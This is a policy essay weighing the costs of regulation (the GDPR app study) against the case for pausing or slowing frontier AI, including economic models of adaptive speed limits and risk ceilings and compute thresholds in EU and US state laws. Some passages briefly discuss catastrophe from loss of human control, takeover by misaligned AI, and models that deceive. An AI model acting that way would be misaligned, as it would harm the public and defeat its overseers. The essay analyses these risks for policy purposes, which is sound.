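The largest measured cost of a recent digital law comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that was passed in April 2016 and took effect on 25 May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler et al., 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. The store held about 2.8 million apps at the end of 2017 and lost almost a third of them by the end of 2018. The number of new apps fell by 47.2% after the law took effect.

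The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3% of usage on average, so losing them did little direct harm. The fall in new apps matters more. In the study's model, a developer launches an app if its expected revenue, *r*, is greater than its development cost, *C*₀. The GDPR raises the cost to *C*₁ and cuts expected revenue by Δ, so the developer now launches the app only if *r* − Δ > *C*₁.

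Janßen and colleagues found that this stricter test removed popular apps as well as ones few people wanted, which suggests that developers could not reliably predict success. The number of new apps reaching 100,000 installations fell by 40%, and the share of all app use going to each quarter's new apps fell by 45.3%, almost as much as the number of new apps. Using a model of how readily people substitute one app for another, they estimated that the benefit to consumers would eventually fall by 32%. Privacy improved modestly. The share of new apps asking for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, fell from roughly 50% to 44%, and some of that decline had begun before the law.

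These figures do not isolate the effect of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues could not find a market unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 37.7% and 50% in six countries outside the EU. Janßen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the law affected developers everywhere, but something else could have caused apps to disappear everywhere.

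A critique from the University of Oxford (2022) concludes that the study probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR, and proposes Google's purge of outdated apps as an alternative explanation. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and it carried out its first large purge in 2018. Its store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March 2018, nearly two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple, which had always removed old apps, saw no similar drop in its total.

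Google's purge is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps. Janßen and colleagues found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google does not control. But the decline began before May 2018 in both stores. Developers may have been anticipating the law, as the study's model predicts, or a crowded market may have been slowing anyway. The study's survey of 650 German developers gives more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law therefore deterred some apps, but it is uncertain how much of the 47.2% fall it caused.

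The effect would probably be different for a rule that applies only to a few large AI developers. Many app makers earn little, so even a modest legal bill can stop them from launching. Suppose a safety rule costs each AI developer $10 million a year. For a company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research and development, that is 1% of the budget and is unlikely to stop it from building a model. In the study's model, *C*₁ would be only slightly larger than *C*₀.

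Lost revenue, Δ, could be much larger. If a regulator holds back a new model for three months, the developer loses three months of sales, and perhaps customers who move to a rival. Thousands of smaller firms that build products on the model also have to wait. The study's finding that success is unpredictable applies to them, because nobody knows beforehand which of their products will be valuable. An exemption for small companies would spare them paperwork, but they would still have to wait for the model.

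### The compliance costs of AI laws

There are few measurements of what AI laws cost. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so researchers have had little time to study either. Most of the available figures are forecasts. For example, the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that complying with the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system priced at €170,000. Checking compliance could add another €3,000 to €7,500. Together these costs come to 5% to 9% of the price. But the estimate covers individual applications, so it is of little use for estimating the cost of regulating a frontier model.

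Better data will be hard to get because companies know what they spend but have an incentive to report a high figure. A law's cost also includes only the additional work it causes, and companies would do some of the required work anyway. Several leading developers were publishing safety frameworks and testing their models for dangerous capabilities before any statute required it. A legislature could ask companies to report staff hours and release delays separately for each duty, and have an auditor check a sample. The delays matter most because they will usually cost a frontier developer more than the paperwork.

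### The case for holding back

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the best-known general argument against early rules in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free by default to try new technologies and business models, and that anyone who wants to stop them should have to show that serious harm is likely. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they appear, through lawsuits, existing law, competition and changes in people's habits. He warns that if governments regulate to prevent every worst case, many of the best outcomes will never happen.

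The GDPR study gives this argument some support. When nobody can tell which products will succeed, officials cannot protect the valuable ones in advance, and a rule that seems to do little harm may prevent something important. But Thierer's approach depends on being able to correct mistakes later. A company can withdraw a bad app or a biased hiring program, and a court can penalise the company, but nobody can reliably withdraw model weights once they are published. Thierer allows for exceptions where serious harm is likely, but for the most dangerous AI systems people dispute how likely it is, and requiring proof before acting raises the evidence dilemma.

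The Trump administration has taken a similar position. Its 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025), warns against "smothering" AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". The administration and its allies in Congress have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill.

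In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so states can keep enforcing theirs unless a court or Congress stops them. Stanton reported that federal AI legislation was largely stalled, and Congress does not seem close to passing a general bar on state AI laws.

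There is a reasonable argument for a single national rule. A developer usually sells the same model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or deal with dozens of conflicting definitions and reporting forms. Congress could solve this by replacing state laws with a federal standard, but the 2025 proposal would have barred the state laws without creating a comparable federal one. It would also have committed the country to one policy for ten years, on evidence that its supporters consider too thin to justify early regulation. The states' experiments, which are one of the few ways to find out what AI rules cost, would have ended.

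### Whether regulation and innovation conflict

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that a country does not have to choose between regulation and innovation. She attributes Europe's shortage of leading technology companies, relative to the United States, mostly to causes other than its stricter regulation, which is often blamed. European start-ups face a market divided by language and national law, and they have less access to investors willing to take risks. Harsh bankruptcy laws punish founders who fail, and the United States has been better at attracting talented immigrants. If she is right, repealing Europe's digital laws might not be enough for it to catch up.

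Bradford's argument is a good answer to people who blame regulation for the whole transatlantic gap, but it does not show that any particular rule does little harm to innovation. The GDPR could have prevented thousands of useful apps even if weak capital markets explain far more of the gap. A legislature deciding whether to act this year needs to know how much useful innovation a specific rule would prevent, and it cannot learn that from a comparison of two continents.

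Eguiluz and colleagues go further and call regulation the foundation of innovation. They cite the drug-testing laws that followed thalidomide, and aviation. In 1959, an airline passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure, and the figure for the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million. They credit increasingly strict safety rules for this improvement, and people plausibly fly more because they trust the system. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved over those decades, and the comparison does not separate their effects from the effects of the rules.

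Eguiluz and colleagues count only "responsible innovation" as innovation, so by their definition a rule that stops a harmful product has stopped no innovation. But a rule can also stop a harmless product whose developer can't afford to comply, and a legislature still has to count that loss. Their more practical suggestion is the *regulatory sandbox*, in which a company tests a system under official supervision before selling it. The EU's AI Act requires member states to provide one. Companies get advice on how to comply, and officials can suspend a test if serious risks appear. A sandbox could reduce the harm done by regulating early by showing which requirements are unworkable before they apply to everyone. It suits a hiring or medical system better than a frontier model, which can be dangerous inside the developer's own company before any supervised trial begins.

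## Deciding whether to wait, slow down or proceed

When a government holds a technology back, people lose some of its benefits, but in the meantime researchers may find out whether it is dangerous. A small example shows when holding it back is worthwhile.

Suppose a technology will be useful for the next ten years, until something better replaces it. If it is safe, it yields 1 unit of benefit a year. If it is harmful, it yields nothing and causes an irreversible loss *H*. The chance that it is harmful is *p*. The government can let people use the technology now or wait a year. If it waits, it has a chance *q* of learning whether the technology is harmful. If it still doesn't know after the year, it allows use anyway.

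Going ahead now is worth 10(1 − *p*) − *pH* on average. Waiting is worth 9(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*pH*, because people lose a year of benefit but the government has a chance *q* of discovering the harm in time to prevent it. Waiting is therefore better when

*q* × *p* × *H* > 1 − *p*

The left side is the harm the government can expect to avoid by waiting, and the right side is the benefit it can expect to lose. If *p* is 5% and *q* is 30%, *H* must exceed about 63 years of benefit.

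Suppose *H* is 100. Going ahead now is worth 9.5 − 5 = 4.5 units, so a government that only compared expected benefits with expected harms would go ahead. But waiting is worth more, at 5.05 units. Economists call the value of keeping such a decision open the *option value of waiting*.

Waiting is worthwhile only if *H* exceeds about 32 years of benefit when *q* is 60%, or about 127 years when *q* is 15%. If *q* is zero, waiting is never worthwhile, because the government will know no more in a year than it does now. A very large *H* (above 190 in this example) would then be a reason to refuse the technology, but not to postpone it. The same test applies to each further year. With *H* at 100, another year's wait is worthwhile only if the chance of getting an answer in that year is above 19%, so a pause should end when people stop learning from it, even if they are still uncertain.

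### The argument over the 2023 letter

The best-known proposal to wait is *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. It called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not quickly do so. During the pause, companies and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, according to the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI* (2023), but the pause never happened.

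Amodei now wants to slow development, but he wrote in September that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compared studying their *alignment* (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the worked example's terms, he thinks *q* was close to zero. He considers it much higher now because researchers can see what goes wrong in current models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

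The AI researcher Nora Belrose made a similar argument from history in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study and spent their time on theory, philosophical debate and toy experiments.

The letter's backers gave their own answer in April, in the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023). Stein-Perlman (2023), in *FLI report*, lists its seven recommendations, which are that governments require outside audits, regulate access to computing power, set up capable AI agencies, make developers liable for harm, prevent and track leaks of models, fund technical safety research, and develop standards for identifying AI-generated content. Only the safety research is the kind of work Amodei had in mind. Most of the others would have prepared governments to act, which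 shortens the lead time even if nobody learns anything new about alignment. *Policymaking in the Pause* also quotes Peter Stone, a professor who wanted people to gain experience of how others use and misuse the current models before companies raced to build the next ones.

Some supporters cared less about the six months. Max Tegmark, who organised the letter, told The Guardian that work on more powerful models should stop until they could meet agreed safety standards. According to The Decoder's report on the interview, he considered the letter a success because it had brought the dangers of AI into mainstream debate. Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, expected the pause to slow progress very little and valued it almost entirely as a precedent for later cooperation.

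Amodei is probably right about alignment research in 2023, but his objection does not address the argument that a pause would give governments time to prepare. Governments did not need a pause for that, however, because they could have started on all seven measures while companies kept training models. Six months is also short for building institutions, given that the EU's AI Act took 39 months.

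The measures themselves were sensible, and governments still need tools like them. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July 2026 by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. It says that society may need "the option to buy time" and that the world lacks the tools to do it. Without such tools, governments cannot choose to wait, even when they might learn a lot by waiting.

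*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The lack of harm is weak evidence, because in the worked example going ahead turns out well 19 times in 20 even when waiting would have been the better choice. The knowledge gained from later models is a better reason, and it supports Amodei's view that there was little to learn from the earlier ones.

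But a sceptic could raise the same objection to a slowdown now. Next year's models will probably be better subjects for research than today's, so there will always be a case for waiting another year. Amodei's best reply is that current models already show the behaviour he fears, whereas those of 2023 did not. He does not estimate how much a year or two of research would achieve.

### Learning by waiting

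In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman apply similar reasoning to a whole economy. They imagine many industries, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If it does, every industry using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some industries cannot switch back.

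Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Each year without one makes it less likely that there will ever be one, and in the model this is true whether or not anyone uses the technology. An industry should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The formula resembles the worked example, except that μ replaces *p*, and λ replaces *q* because the disaster's arrival reveals the truth.

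Because μ falls over time, the best policy is to adopt the new technology first in the industries where the damage would be smallest, then speed up once a disaster looks unlikely. To illustrate, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of disaster, an average wait of 20 years if one is coming, damage of one to five times an industry's output, and a 50% chance that an industry cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The new one takes about 40 years to reach every industry if it improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%.

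In this model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly where its damage would be greater than its benefit. Damage grows with capability, so a faster-improving technology would do more harm once people were stuck with it. Faster improvement also places more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so a short delay at the start loses a smaller share of it. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefit, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

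The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable for AI. In the illustration, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so society loses nothing by ignoring it at first. Putting the numbers for the 2.6% case into the adoption condition shows that no industry should switch for about 18 years. AI is already useful, so delaying its use means losing benefits from the first day. The model also assumes that the technology improves at the same rate whether or not anyone buys it. AI companies fund development partly from sales, so slower adoption would probably slow both the improvements and the dangers.

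Companies left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each industry could correct both problems, but a government would need to know the likely damage in each one. A single tax would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman also suggest keeping the most dangerous industries out until a set date and letting the others choose freely. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it is closer to a temporary ban than to the supervised trials in the AI Act.

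The model has no rival countries, and its government always knows when a disaster has happened. In reality, a company might conceal evidence of harm. The government would then mistake the lack of reported harm for evidence of safety and let a dangerous technology spread. Acemoglu and Lensman also leave out rules about how people use a technology, and accept that faster adoption might be best if such rules could prevent misuse.

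### Learning from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that we can learn about a technology's effects just by waiting. He calls learning this way "lab learning" and thinks it works well for products such as drugs, which behave much the same in a trial as in ordinary use. It works less well when the effects depend on how people respond. For example, AI might discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but it might also give them new ways to learn, and only widespread use would show the overall effect.

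Gans's model has two periods. In the first, the government chooses what share of the economy uses AI, and its chance of discovering a harm that exists equals that share. If half the economy uses AI, that chance is 50%.

Suppose that using AI everywhere for one period yields 1 unit of benefit and, if AI is harmful, does 4 units of damage. A government that expected to learn nothing would allow AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Now suppose the chance is 30%. Full adoption loses 0.2 units on average in the first period, but the government learns whether AI is harmful. It then ends AI use if so, and otherwise people keep benefiting. If a unit in the second period counts as 0.9 of a unit now, the 70% chance of benefiting in that period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 units. Going ahead is therefore worth 0.43 units overall, compared with 0 for refusing.

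This argument holds only if AI adoption can be reversed. If it can't, learning makes an optimistic government more careful and can make a pessimistic one bolder. With the same numbers and a 20% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would allow AI everywhere. If it could learn from use, its best choice would be to start with about 69% of the economy and extend AI to the rest if no harm appeared. At a 26% chance of harm, a government that expected to learn nothing would refuse AI altogether, but one that could learn from use would start with about 47% of the economy.

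The table shows how the prospect of learning changes the best rate of adoption in the first period. An optimist here is a government that would allow AI even if it expected to learn nothing.

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **People learn from use** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, often faster for a pessimist |
| **People learn without use** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

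Gans probably overstates the case for fast adoption by tying the chance of discovering a harm so closely to the scale of use. In his model, a trial covering 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of revealing a harm, but drug trials reveal many side effects with a few thousand patients. If a small release reveals most of what a large one would, the need to learn from use supports a careful trial rather than fast adoption.

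He is also thinking of harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and respond to. Learning from use is a poor way to find out whether a model will escape human control, because the first clear evidence may be an irreversible loss of control. Pre-release tests, a form of lab learning, are not reliable enough on their own. Regulators of frontier models therefore have reason to want both kinds of learning, with use expanding only as fast as the evidence justifies.

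Like Acemoglu and Lensman, Gans leaves out rival countries and the difficulty of enforcement. In his model, the government sets the rate of adoption directly, and any sign of harm is unmistakable. In practice, evidence is often ambiguous, and the company that sells an AI model owns much of the data on how people use it.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), by the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, recommended a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments. Their later paper, *Technology Speed Limits*, combines both kinds of learning. It models a company that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The technology may be good or bad for society. People find out by scaling it up, which may do irreversible harm, and by letting time pass, which delays the benefits.

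In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more willing to take risks than society is, because it does not bear all the harm or takes a large share of the gains. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies, fixed caps or any other rule based on what it can observe. They show that the regulator should use an *adaptive speed limit*, which caps how far the company may scale the technology at each date, based on what the regulator knows by then. The company pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology.

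The first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee. Under this rule, society does at least as well on average as it would if the regulator controlled the technology directly, whatever the company privately knows and however much it likes risk. No rule can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not.

The regulator does not have to make the company reveal its private knowledge, because that knowledge can only improve the outcome. If the company always goes right up to the cap, it follows the regulator's own plan. If it stops short, it has a reason, such as bad results from an internal test or a wish to keep its options open in case bad news arrives later. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, anything that persuades it to hold back should persuade society too.

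The second theorem is about whether the regulator will keep to its rule. A rule is *time-consistent* if the regulator never has reason to replace it later with a better one. The regulator may learn that it no longer needs to guard against some possibility, or have less reason to carry out its plan once the technology has advanced. A company that expects the rule to change may rush ahead or hold back to influence the next one. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when there is a finite number of technology levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee.

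This is because the cap at each date is already what the regulator would choose with its current knowledge. Other rules with the same guarantee use the same cap but add payments that encourage the company to move up towards it, and the regulator would later do better by changing them. A pause of exactly six months would also be hard to keep to. The government would want to end it early if researchers found after two months that the danger was small, and to extend it if they found after five that the danger was serious.

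Both theorems still hold if slower scaling gives people time to make the technology safer, through research or new laws. But they protect a regulator only against ignorance about the company. To set the cap, the regulator still has to judge how likely the technology is to be harmful and how bad the harm would be.

The model also has only one company, so no rival can move ahead while it waits. It assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and that the company always obeys the cap. In practice, a developer could hide a training run. The regulator needs honest information about the technology's level and effects, though not everything the company knows. Time-consistency also assumes that the regulator keeps wanting what is best for society, but elections and lobbying can move a cap for other reasons. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should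 set them and how to enforce them. Any law on speed limits, such as the one Amodei proposes, would have to specify all three.

### Limiting both danger and delay

Slowing down is harder for a country with a foreign rival, because it may lose its lead if it waits too long. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can promise both to keep the risk of an irreversible loss of human control over AI below a monthly ceiling and to keep the delay within the time a rival would need to catch up.

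In Gan's model, a developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous, but the regulator does not know how productive this research is. Its productivity has a similar role to *q* in the worked example, except that successful research makes the technology safer instead of revealing whether it is safe.

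The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Its scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. At full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped, so development can take at most 30 months. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three leading companies.

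Without any safety research, the danger from the final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. At Gan's central estimate of productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months when the developer uses all its computing power for safety. The work takes at least 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan's central estimate, the work takes more than 30 months, and no rule can make it possible to keep both promises.

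Gan proposes a plan that would keep both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the central estimate. The developer first uses all its computing power for safety research for a year. It then develops its models as it would have at full speed, but a year later. Because its total computing power quadruples in that year, this development takes an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and the developer uses the rest for more safety research. At that minimum productivity, the plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% in the full-speed scenario. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

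The more productive the regulator can be sure safety research is, the less customers have to give up:

| Lowest productivity the regulator must allow for (central estimate = 1) | Can it promise both? | Loss of services over five years | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% | 8% |
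| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% | 8% |

The plan would be more severe at first than the 13% figure suggests. Customers would receive no AI services until development finished in month 30. The developer would also have no income from customers until then, yet in the model its computing power keeps growing as usual.

Gan says the inputs are forecasters' judgments, not measurements. The 75% chance at full speed is higher than many others would accept. Gan cites a forecasting group that put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25% by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. A lower figure would not change the productivity the plan needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but customers would get less risk reduction for the services they give up. If the full-speed chance were 10%, the same proportional reduction would leave about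 0.6%, so customers would give up 13% of services to avoid roughly 9 percentage points of risk instead of 67.

The central estimate of safety research's productivity is also a guess, because nobody has measured it. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of outside safety reviews would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that system as equivalent to a 12-month initial pause and calculates that each month of safety research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. One rule Gan tests slows development by reserving computing power for customers and safety. If safety research achieved nothing, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because dangerous models would be in use for longer.

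The plan also depends on lessons from early models still protecting people from later ones. Amodei denies this for the models of 2023 in his comparison with bacteria. If half the knowledge became useless by the end of the period, safety research would have to be more productive than the central estimate for the plan to work.

Gan's results also weaken the sceptic's case for always delaying a slowdown. If half the early knowledge is lost and the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, the best time to begin a 12-month pause is about nine months into the scenario. The chance of catastrophe is then 27%, compared with 30% if the pause begins at once. Waiting for better models therefore gains little, even on assumptions that favour delay. But neither pause would keep the monthly danger below Gan's ceiling.

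The ceiling alone provides less protection than it seems to. If the danger stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be about 77%. The chance under the plan is much lower only because the plan keeps the danger far below the ceiling for most of that time. A regulator that wanted to limit the total chance of catastrophe would do better to cap it directly.

Gan's model represents the rival only as a fixed date, so the rival does not speed up or slow down in response to what the leading country does. The model also assumes that the developer always follows the rule and that outside assessors can measure the monthly danger, which nobody yet knows how to do. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, so a developer could report capability research as safety research and appear to comply while racing ahead.

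## Using training compute as the trigger

A monthly limit on danger, like the one in Gan's model, is of little use to a regulator who cannot measure the danger. Lawmakers have instead turned to training compute, which developers can measure. It is the clearest single trigger in AI law, and the European Union and three American states use it to decide which models need special rules.

### Estimating a model's training compute

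An estimate needs only two numbers. One is the model's number of *parameters*, the adjustable values inside it, which are mostly its weights. The other is the number of *tokens* it learns from, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. For each token, the model does roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction. Working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. So

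training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below California's of 10²⁶. To reach California's threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens.

Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. The formula covers only *pretraining*, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then apply *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for good answers and can also take a lot of compute. California's law counts this later training too. A developer can get the total from its own records, but outsiders usually have to guess every number in the formula.

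### What crossing the line sets off

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

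California's SB 53 sets the line ten times higher and reserves its strictest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The 10²⁶ threshold comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which predates any model trained with that much compute. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) argues that neither number has a strong technical basis.

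New York's RAISE Act originally had a second test, which required at least $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's wording. Illinois uses the same definition in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, points out that SB 315 is the only American law that requires independent third-party audits of developers' safety practices.

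| Law | Compute line | Other tests | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Developer can rebut the presumption | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | $500 million revenue for the strictest duties | Disclosure, safety framework, incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | As in California | Similar to California, plus independent audits |

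The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It considers compulsory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That is a good reason to let developers write their own safety frameworks. But a transparency law must still define which developers it covers, and all three states do so with a fixed number, which is itself a prescriptive rule.

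### The case for compute

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest advice on choosing such a number. Governor Newsom requested the report after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. It describes four kinds of threshold and recommends asking when each can first be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check the result.

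| What the threshold measures | Example | When it is first available | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Staff numbers or revenue | Before training | Small companies can build influential models |
| The cost of the model | Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Weak guide to risk |
| The model itself | Score on a test of cyberattack skills | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
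| The model's impact | Number of business users | After release | The developer may not know, especially if it published the weights |

The greatest advantage of using training compute as the trigger is that it can be estimated before training starts, because a developer has to budget for the run. The developer can then prepare to comply, and a government can require better security before there is a model to steal. A rule based on capability tests cannot apply until the model exists, and one based on the number of users applies even later.

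A large training run is also hard to hide. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁶ operations would keep 30,000 chips busy for about 96 days. The data centre's owner would notice, so an inspector could check a developer's figure against the data centre's records. Independent checks matter because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may widely conclude that it doesn't, as Bommasani and colleagues warn from New York's experience with earlier AI rules.

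A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million at $2 an hour per chip, not counting staff or failed experiments. Few small companies can spend that much, so a threshold at that level exempts nearly all of them without officials having to examine their products.

### How the line goes stale

Setting a fixed threshold means assuming that a given amount of compute will keep producing roughly the same capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. If so, the compute needed to reach the same result after *t* years is the original amount divided by 6ᵗ. The table applies this to a model that initially took just over 10²⁶ operations to train, and shows how many H100 chips could finish the run in 96 days.

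| Years later | Compute for the same result | Chips needed | Compute lines it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 30,000 | The EU's and the states' |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,000 | The EU's only |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 830 | None |

The developer escapes California's law almost at once and the EU's presumption after about 15 months, even though the model is as capable and dangerous as the original. Compute also loses some of two advantages as a trigger, because 830 chips are much easier to hide than 30,000 and many more companies can afford them. The timing is uncertain, since under Barnett's range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ could take between 7 and 25 months.

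A single yearly rate may also exaggerate what small developers can do. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. In its hypothetical example, a design saves almost nothing at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. The second-year figure in the table could therefore be too low, because gains measured on developers' largest runs might shrink on a run 36 times smaller.

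Developers can stay below a training-compute threshold even without better algorithms. Distillation gives a small model much of a large one's ability at a fraction of the compute, and New York's amendments removed the provision that would have covered it. Newer models also gain ability by using more compute on each question, which does not count as training compute.

The threshold covers more and more models because leading companies keep enlarging their training runs. The first notable model above 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites projections by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If the most advanced models are far beyond the threshold by 2030, most of those 200 will pose no unusual danger. A fixed threshold can therefore cover large models that have become ordinary while missing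 efficient ones that are dangerous.

### Frontier models below the line

There is now some evidence that this has begun. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the explanation that algorithmic progress has outpaced growth in compute. Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong discussion (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). These models are therefore below the line even by California's broad way of counting.

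Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more than 10²⁶ operations. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California's law, because one model above the threshold is enough, and it must keep a safety framework. But duties tied to a particular model, such as publishing a report at release, would not apply to its models below the threshold. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could release an equally capable model and have no duty under these laws to publish anything about it.

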